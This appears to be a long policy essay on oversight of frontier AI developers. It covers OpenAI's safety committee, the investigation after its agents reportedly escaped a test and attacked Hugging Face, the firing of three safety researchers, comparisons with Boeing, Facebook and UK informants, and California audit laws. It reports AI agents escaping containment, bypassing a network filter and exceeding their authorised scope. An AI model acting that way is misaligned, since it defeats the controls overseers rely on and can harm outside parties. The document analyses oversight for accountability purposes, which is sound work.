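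The public knows about these failures because Anthropic looked for, found and published them, so they don't show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no such failures, but it may also not have looked for them, or have found them and kept quiet. Publicly known failures are therefore not a representative sample of those that happened.

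**Illustration 7. Silence is weak evidence of a clean record.** Imagine 100 developers, half of which have had a serious lapse. Of those 50, 20 discover the lapse and 10 publish it. The other 90 developers are silent, and 40 of them have had a lapse. A silent developer therefore has a 44 per cent chance of having had one, compared with 50 per cent for all developers. An observer who ranked developers by published failures would put the ten that looked for lapses and disclosed them at the bottom.

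The same problem affects any judgement of Anthropic alone. Its list leaves out whatever it did not find, as well as the details it redacted. A company may also find it easier to publish a lapse that seems to have hurt nobody than one that exposes it to a lawsuit. Mowshowitz's favourable view of the report depends on how much Anthropic has disclosed. If the published failures are a large part of the total, he finds the number of mistakes unsurprising, but if Anthropic is holding back worse ones, he would think much less of it.

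Outsiders can reduce the problem by asking every developer what it searched as well as what it found. A report of no incidents is weak evidence if the developer searched 10,000 hand-picked transcripts, and considerably stronger if it searched 481 million. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and received no answer. If every developer had to answer that question and describe how it had counted, outsiders would learn more from a reported zero than they do from no answer.

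## OpenAI's safety committees and the dismissal of three researchers

The board's Safety and Security Committee is OpenAI's highest internal check on safety. The board created it in May 2024, when many of the company's safety staff were leaving. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety, including two researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over an alleged leak.

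At first the committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were then the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

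Formal power over a chief executive can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, reportedly because directors thought he had misled them. According to Transformer, 95 per cent of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and the attempt to remove him failed. A committee that halted an important launch could meet similar resistance.

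The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's position in October 2025. They supervise charities, and because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, they could set conditions for restructuring its commercial arm. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair can observe the commercial company's board meetings but is not a member of that board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits. OpenAI made these commitments to officials with legal powers, so it cannot drop them as easily as it can rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

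The committee has also had a specialist member, Paul Christiano, since September 2026. He helped develop a standard way of training models from human feedback when he worked at OpenAI. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

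Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has given outsiders little to verify. Citing TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Kolter, however, had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents.

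### What outsiders could examine after the Hugging Face attack

The most serious of those incidents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. Hundreds of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

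*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October from 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar. Citing The New York Times, the Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, internal oversight found the problem but could not get anyone to fix it.

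In late October OpenAI announced that, in a replay of the incident, its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might have given the company time to stop it, although engineers who build a monitor after an attack already know what to look for.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, and two employees of METR, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI was conducting its own investigation and repairs. METR could therefore examine what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's staff had overseen them properly.

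The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They asked OpenAI for data and spoke in some depth to nine researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 more transcripts from a broader search, some of them duplicates.

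METR then tested whether the set was complete by taking 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looking for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on their main message board. This check takes little effort and is a better safeguard than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

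AI agents did most of the reading, because the transcripts were far too long for three people. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR kept the right to tell readers whether anything important was missing, and said that nothing was, apart from cases it noted. An investigator who needs a company's invitation to return has a reason to be lenient. METR admitted that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

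A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer had tighter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. This time the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws.

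METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which OpenAI's terms in August did not allow.

### The leak inquiry

Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

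All three had campaigned on safety inside the company. Korbak and Balesni wanted to preserve chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because overseers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. They feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning where overseers could not read it. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

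On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak within weeks. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking to the news site. They found that some of the researchers had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with him and had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

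About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

### The two accounts

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules, not for their beliefs. In a 9 October statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said it would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

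OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a reference to a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has not published what information the three mishandled.

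The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy and their contact with outside evaluators, and that its stated reasons are a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him which messages it meant. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He thinks the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

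Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He had helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. He said he shared it with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised the two to speak, and with the company's secrets removed. He had also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

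Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had later opened a sensitive email by mistake. She said she told the executive at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company did not have a problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thought Wang did wrong.

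All three deny leaking to The Information or giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI searched for a leak, that Korbak was METR's contact, that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang had access to the inbox. They disagree about whether confidential information left the company and why OpenAI fired the three researchers. No public document settles either question. The deleted messages might have helped, but neither side can now use them to show whether the chats were harmless. Disappearing messages may be a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, as Korbak said, but they are a poor choice for conversations with an auditor, because both sides may later need to prove what was said.

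The fact that the dismissed researchers were safety advocates does not by itself show OpenAI's motive, because an honest search for a leak to safety groups would also tend to lead to safety advocates. Still, Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of the company's record. In April 2024, for instance, it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, though he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

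**Illustration 8. A leak inquiry starts with the people who talk to outsiders.** Suppose one in ten of a company's employees is an outspoken safety advocate. If the company picked three employees at random, the chance that all three were advocates would be 1 in 1,000. If it instead picked three at random from the 20 employees who regularly talk to outside safety groups, 15 of whom are advocates, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

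The same overlap would make a leak inquiry a convenient cover for an executive who wanted to get rid of critics, so the identities of the three researchers are weak evidence of why they were dismissed.

### A company that judges its own case

Staff who work with outside evaluators need some exemption from the ordinary duty of confidentiality, because they have to tell evaluators things that their colleagues may not tell anyone. Korbak's job depended on such an exemption. According to Financial Express, the researchers said that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI developed its internal policies as it went along. OpenAI replied that the policies were clear. It could support this by publishing the rules on contact with evaluators that were in force in August, which should not reveal anything about its models or the three employees. If there were no such rules, OpenAI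 set the limits of the exemption afterwards.

OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rule, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. The researchers had to explain themselves to people who could fire them. Nobody outside the company can require OpenAI to show that it was right, except through a court case, such as one under a whistleblower law. If the three did leak secrets, this also harms OpenAI, because it has no credible way to prove that they did.

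OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep some of the evidence private. It owes its former employees some privacy, and competitors would like to know how its models work. If a developer could never discipline safety staff for a leak, they would be exempt from its confidentiality rules.

But someone could read the file without publishing it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their case to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, because those bodies oversee safety. The published reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. The Safety and Security Committee could ask a lawyer who does no other work for OpenAI to find out whether the rule existed in writing before the researchers broke it, whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs, and whether the researchers had criticized anyone who decided on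 the dismissals. The lawyer could publish the answers without disclosing any secrets.

The House Democrats asked some similar questions in their October letter. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer but, as members of the minority party, could not compel it to do so.

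The dismissals could weaken outside oversight even if they were justified. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who do not know why three colleagues were dismissed have good reason to say less. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and he regards clear rules as an early test.

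In November OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors, which at least answers the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end such work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and could publicly explain the limits on their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives more of the terms. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has better rights than the reviewers of the monitoring system had in the summer, but these are of little use if employees are too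 frightened to tell Apollo what to look for.

### When OpenAI did stop

OpenAI has also lost time and a product because of its internal oversight. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* instead links the pause to incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks on US government websites.

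At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Developers give up revenue when they shelve a model, so this is good evidence that a bad test result can change what OpenAI does.

The company was under outside pressure each time. By August, Hugging Face had made the attack public, METR was examining the records, and over a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. By late September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that drew lawmakers' attention, and Altman had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. It would then have been very hard to defend releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority.

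GPT-6.1 Astra is still the strongest case for internal oversight, because outsiders did not have the test results. In September, OpenAI acted on a danger that it could have kept to itself, at least until something went wrong, whereas in August the damage had already happened and was public knowledge. Public accounts attribute the September decision to the company rather than to its Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release.

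The closest comparison is the warnings from the two employees before July. They also concerned models that might misbehave in tests, but the public did not know about them, and the executives kept to the schedule. Public attention may have made the difference. But the executives also learned from the attack how serious the problem was, and they might have acted even if nobody else had found out. OpenAI may also have quietly dropped other dangerous plans that outsiders would never hear about. It also spent months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, when it faced far less scrutiny.

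According to the House Democrats, the September pause was still in force in late October. They asked OpenAI to keep it until independent oversight was in place, but OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

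## Delegated inspection and rule exemptions outside AI

Aircraft makers, social networks and police forces also let some people check their own employer's work or act outside the ordinary rules. Three cases, at Boeing, Facebook and British police forces, are much better documented publicly than any at an AI developer.

### Boeing employees who inspect for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new American aircraft design before anyone can sell it or fly passengers in it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this delegation worked at Boeing.

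The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it began to authorise whole companies instead, which let Boeing choose its own inspectors with little FAA involvement. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf, while Boeing paid and supervised them. They usually took questions to Boeing's managers and advisers, who decided what to pass on to the FAA. This saved the FAA's experts from handling many enquiries, but Boeing heard about problems first.

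The FAA office that oversaw these Boeing inspectors had 42 or 45 staff, depending on the official review. About half were engineers, so each engineer had more than 60 inspectors to oversee.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two MAX aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

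### What the inspectors knew

Boeing's inspectors knew about several of the problems. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Several inspectors learned of this but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016 another inspector asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it later did on the first flight that crashed, pushing the nose down more than 20 times. His colleagues made minor adjustments after deciding that repeated activation broke no requirement, and the FAA never heard about his concern.

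Some of these inspectors raised their concerns inside Boeing, but colleagues explained them away. An AI safety team that can report only to its own managers could fail in the same way, even if it found the danger and reported it honestly.

Access to the board may not be enough either. In February 2019 Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to every Boeing director about exhausted workers and poor quality control. He said none of them replied. The directors had no duty to explain why they did nothing. The second 737 MAX crash came less than three weeks later, but a reply might not have prevented it, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash.

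The FAA made its own mistakes. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it did not tell the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's inspectors. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the change but did not tell that office either. In some disputes, such as one over lightning protection on the 787, senior FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Managers can therefore override experts at an external regulator, just as they can inside a company.

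Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which examined delegation at Boeing but not at other manufacturers. Delegation had also coexisted with an excellent safety record, with one passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers often did more than 90 per cent of the certification work. The stronger criticism is that the FAA delegated certification work on a new and critical system and then did not make sure it would hear about problems. The evidence does not show that company inspectors always miss dangers.

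Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and a draft FAA review supported this. If so, an audit that checked only for compliance would have passed the aircraft. The yearly review of Anthropic's procedures has the same weakness, because it also checks only for compliance.

### Pressure on the inspectors

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its inspectors, and more than 520 answered. Of these, 39 per cent had perceived potential "undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their two roles. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 per cent understood how to report pressure, though this is little reassurance if many were afraid to report it.

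As with surveys of internal auditors, the result depends on who answered. If Boeing had 1,500 inspectors at the time, the true share who felt pressure could be from 14 to 79 per cent. Even the lowest figure would mean about 200 people. According to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, the survey covered a range of airliners, so it does not show how much pressure there was on the MAX in particular.

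Boeing did not include the survey in its formal response to Congress, which received it from an individual. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020), after both aircraft had crashed.

The problem extended beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a whistleblower at GE Aviation who had to both prepare engines to pass tests and conduct those tests on the FAA's behalf.

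### What the 2020 reform changed

Before the crashes, Congress had been trying to make certification simpler and faster. Afterward, Congress turned to improving safety and oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In December 2020 it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

Under the U.S. Code, the FAA now approves or rejects each person a manufacturer wants to use as an inspector. A company can put someone to work before that decision for no more than 30 days, and only if the FAA is satisfied that the company has systems to keep such people's decisions reliable. Congress also added a section on interference with inspectors' duties to *Title 49, Chapter 447*.

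These changes give the regulator more say over who inspects, but the manufacturer still pays the inspectors. Remarks for a later Senate hearing, published by Senator Cantwell's office, also refer to an expert panel's concerns about whether the FAA can effectively oversee Boeing's safety management system.

Boeing's inspectors closely resemble an AI developer's model testers, who also judge a product their employer wants to launch. The biggest difference is that Boeing's inspectors acted for a regulator that could refuse a certificate, whereas most AI testers act only for the company. Aviation also has detailed standards that engineers have developed over decades. A government that let AI developers certify their own models would have to rely on much less settled tests. It could still copy the parts of the aviation system that would have helped most, by choosing or approving the testers itself,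 speaking to them without their managers present, and requiring them to report serious concerns even when no rule has been broken.

### Facebook's protected accounts

Meta built Facebook's cross-check programme to prevent wrongful enforcement of its content rules, according to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). The company told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day. Under cross-check, if Meta's systems flagged a post by a prominent account, the post could stay up until someone took a second look.

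A second review becomes an exemption if it comes late or never. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of Meta's cross-check programme, based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* recounts that the programme had exempted high-profile users from some or all of the rules. The Journal reported that it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Posts that Facebook would otherwise have removed received billions of views, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

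An internal Facebook review in 2019, which the Journal obtained, called the practice a breach of trust and concluded that the company could not defend it in public. The reviewers could not end the programme themselves, and outsiders did not know enough about it to add any pressure.

Facebook also had an outside check, the Oversight Board, which it created to review its content decisions. In May 2021 the Board ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. In its written response the following month, Facebook said that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. The company later admitted that it should not have said this, and the Board accused it of not being "fully forthcoming". Without access to the list, the Board could not check this claim until someone leaked the documents.

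An exemption list tends to grow because leaving a name off can cause trouble for the employee who maintains it, while leaving one on harms people she never hears from. She may get an angry phone call if she leaves a celebrity off, but the victim of an abusive account on the list is a stranger who does not know the list exists. According to R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check*, the cross-check programme often had the opposite of its intended effect because it shielded abusive behaviour by some of the people it was meant to protect from error.

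**Illustration 9. Expiry dates limit a list's growth.** Suppose a company adds 1,000 names to an exemption list every month and removes 1 per cent of the names already on it. After five years the list has about 45,000 names and is still growing. If the company adds new names at the same rate, but every exemption expires after a year and one in five is renewed, the list levels off at about 15,000.

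In an opinion published in December 2022, the Board accepted that cross-check had some value in preventing mistakes, but concluded that its design did not meet Meta's human rights responsibilities or values. It objected in particular that severely harmful posts could stay up during the review, according to DeMastri (2022). Meta could take more than five days on average to reach a decision, by which time many people would have seen the post.

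Meta accepted most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this could make them targets. That worry is reasonable, but the refusal leaves outsiders unable to see who benefits. The programme continues, and Meta renamed part of it in April 2024.

The opinion also drew criticism of the Board. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) acknowledges that the Board was direct about Meta's attention to corporate interests, but argues that the Board's own structure repeats some of the design choices it condemned. An AI developer that sets up its own outside panel could face similar criticism.

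Cross-check resembles the exemption that reached Anthropic's contractors because both had a sensible purpose but spread far beyond the people who needed them. However, Facebook was protecting influential customers, not staff whose work required an exemption. Cross-check's failures were also easier for outsiders to notice, since anyone could see an abusive post that stayed up. Conversations with an unfiltered AI model are private, so an AI developer's exemption list could grow for longer before anyone complained.

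### British informants who may commit crimes

An informant inside a drug gang may have to break the law to keep the gang's trust. The United Kingdom's Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 lets the police, MI5 and certain other public bodies, including the Environment Agency, authorise such crimes in advance. The Act also covers undercover officers.

A designated officer in the agency that runs an informant decides whether to authorise the informant to commit a crime. The officer must believe that the crime is necessary to protect national security or the country's economic well-being, or to prevent or detect crime or disorder. The officer must also believe that the crime is proportionate, and consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same thing. The authorisation covers only the conduct it describes. If it allows an informant to handle stolen goods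 and he assaults someone, he has no protection for the assault.

The agency must then notify a judicial commissioner in writing as soon as reasonably practicable and within seven days. It must do the same when it cancels an authorisation. The prime minister appoints the commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, for fixed terms but generally cannot remove one early unless both houses of Parliament agree. This protection against removal is much like the one Caputo wants for AI safety teams, except that the commissioners are outside the agencies they check.

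Critics such as the campaign group Reprieve object that the Act has no list of crimes that an agency may never authorise. Canadian law bars its intelligence service from authorising conduct such as intentional killing or sexual assault. The British government argued that gangs could use such a list to test suspected informants by asking them to commit a forbidden crime. It also pointed out that the agencies must still obey human rights law.

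Another weakness is that the authorisation takes effect before the commissioner has to see it, so the informant may already have committed the crime by then. The commissioner can raise concerns, but the Act does not expressly let the commissioner cancel the authorisation. A victim may never learn that the state permitted the crime and so may not know to complain. The public depends for information on the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual report, from which the prime minister can remove sensitive passages before publication.

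Even so, somebody outside the agency learns about each authorisation within days. An AI developer could similarly tell an outside reviewer which tester had switched off which safeguard, for what task and for how long. Model testers usually have less need for secrecy than informants, whose lives may depend on it.

The system would not have caught every failure at Anthropic, because an agency can report only the exemptions it knows about. Nobody at the company seems to have realised that its software flag covered 50,000 contractors, so nobody would have sent a notice. An outside reviewer would also need to compare the notices with the list of accounts that can bypass a safeguard. A British agency must by law notify the commissioner, but an AI developer that promised to send such notices voluntarily could stop.

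### Who can end the exemption

| | Boeing's inspectors | Facebook's cross-check | British informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The FAA, which since 2020 also approves each inspector | Meta | A designated officer in the informant's agency |
| Who sees it | The FAA, although it relies on Boeing's staff to report problems | Meta's staff, and the public only after a leak | The agency and a judicial commissioner |
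| Who can end it | The FAA | Meta, while the Oversight Board can only recommend changes | The agency, while the commissioner can raise concerns |

The FAA is the only outside body in the table with clear authority to end the arrangement, and it has used that authority slowly. In one case, it became concerned about an industry engineer's work in 1997 but let him keep his status until the end of 2000. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes such removals as very rare. An outside reviewer of an AI developer's exemptions could face the same delay if each withdrawal required an investigation. If exemptions instead expired unless the reviewer renewed them, the safety team would have to show that it still needed them, and a slow review would not keep a doubtful exemption in force.

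## Outside auditors and legal duties for AI developers

California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but does not require them to let outsiders check their compliance. Most outside checks are still voluntary, and the developer usually has a large say in who does the checking, what they see and how long they have.

### California's laws

SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* adds that they must report certain critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers who report serious risks.

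The duty to comply applies to decisions inside the company. A developer that skips a test it promised breaks the law even if it never misleads the public about the results. But executives largely decide how much to promise. A framework that commits them only to "consider" testing models before internal use, rather than to test every one, leaves them free to skip the tests. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in part, and Anthropic's compliance framework may not bind it at all.

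The whistleblower protection may cover more, because an employee can report a serious risk whether or not it appears in the framework. It may be less useful to staff like Tomek Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI was about his everyday contact with an outside evaluator.

In September 2026 California added two laws about those who check AI developers. Under SB 813, a state agency can designate "independent verification organisations", which have to show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. Hiring one is voluntary. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a verifier charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending verifiers that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings.

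Banning payment by results deals with only part of the problem. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, advisers paid a fixed fee were still biased towards their clients.

Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the system's audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's legal briefing *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This possible benefit also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient verifier.

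AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes outside checks of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework, but it might not include laboratory tests that only measure whether a model could help make a weapon.

An auditor may not assess a system it helped to build, or take on a client if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors going to work for clients is weaker. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could negotiate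 a job with the developer the day after signing the report. The experiments on internal auditors who hope to become managers give some reason to worry about this.

The auditor's report must describe whether the company kept to its own safety standards, as far as the audit covered them, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. The report would help expose a safety team that had switched off a filter without permission, but it would be less useful against a bad exemption that the company's standards allowed.

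The auditor has to give this report to the company, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. It also does not require the auditor to send it to the board, so the executives whose decisions it criticises could read it first. Verifiers under SB 813 report to the state every year, but on their methods, governance and funding. The public could therefore learn who checked a developer and how, without learning that the developer had failed.

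AB 1405 also protects an audit firm's employees if they report that the firm has broken the law's rules. For example, an employee whose manager tells her to hide a conflict of interest can go to the attorney general. This is a useful check on auditors, but it covers misconduct by the audit firm, not dangers its employees find at the developer.

Neither new law will have much effect soon. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency originally had until 2028 to write its criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until 2029 to set up a register of auditors. After the summer's security incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom brought both deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves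 To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the criteria are now due by May 2027 and the register by December 2027. Auditors still do not have to register until January 2029.

The order also asked officials to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether the law should go further, including by placing independent auditors inside frontier developers, having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Auditors with a legal right to be on site would be a much stronger check than the ones developers now invite in.

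### Federal and European rules

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, these verifiers would audit how developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. As of September, the bill had not become law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

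Connecticut has chosen a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

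On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor after a critical report without breaking the law.

| | Status | Does a developer have to hire an outside checker? | What it reaches inside the company |
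|---|---|---|---|
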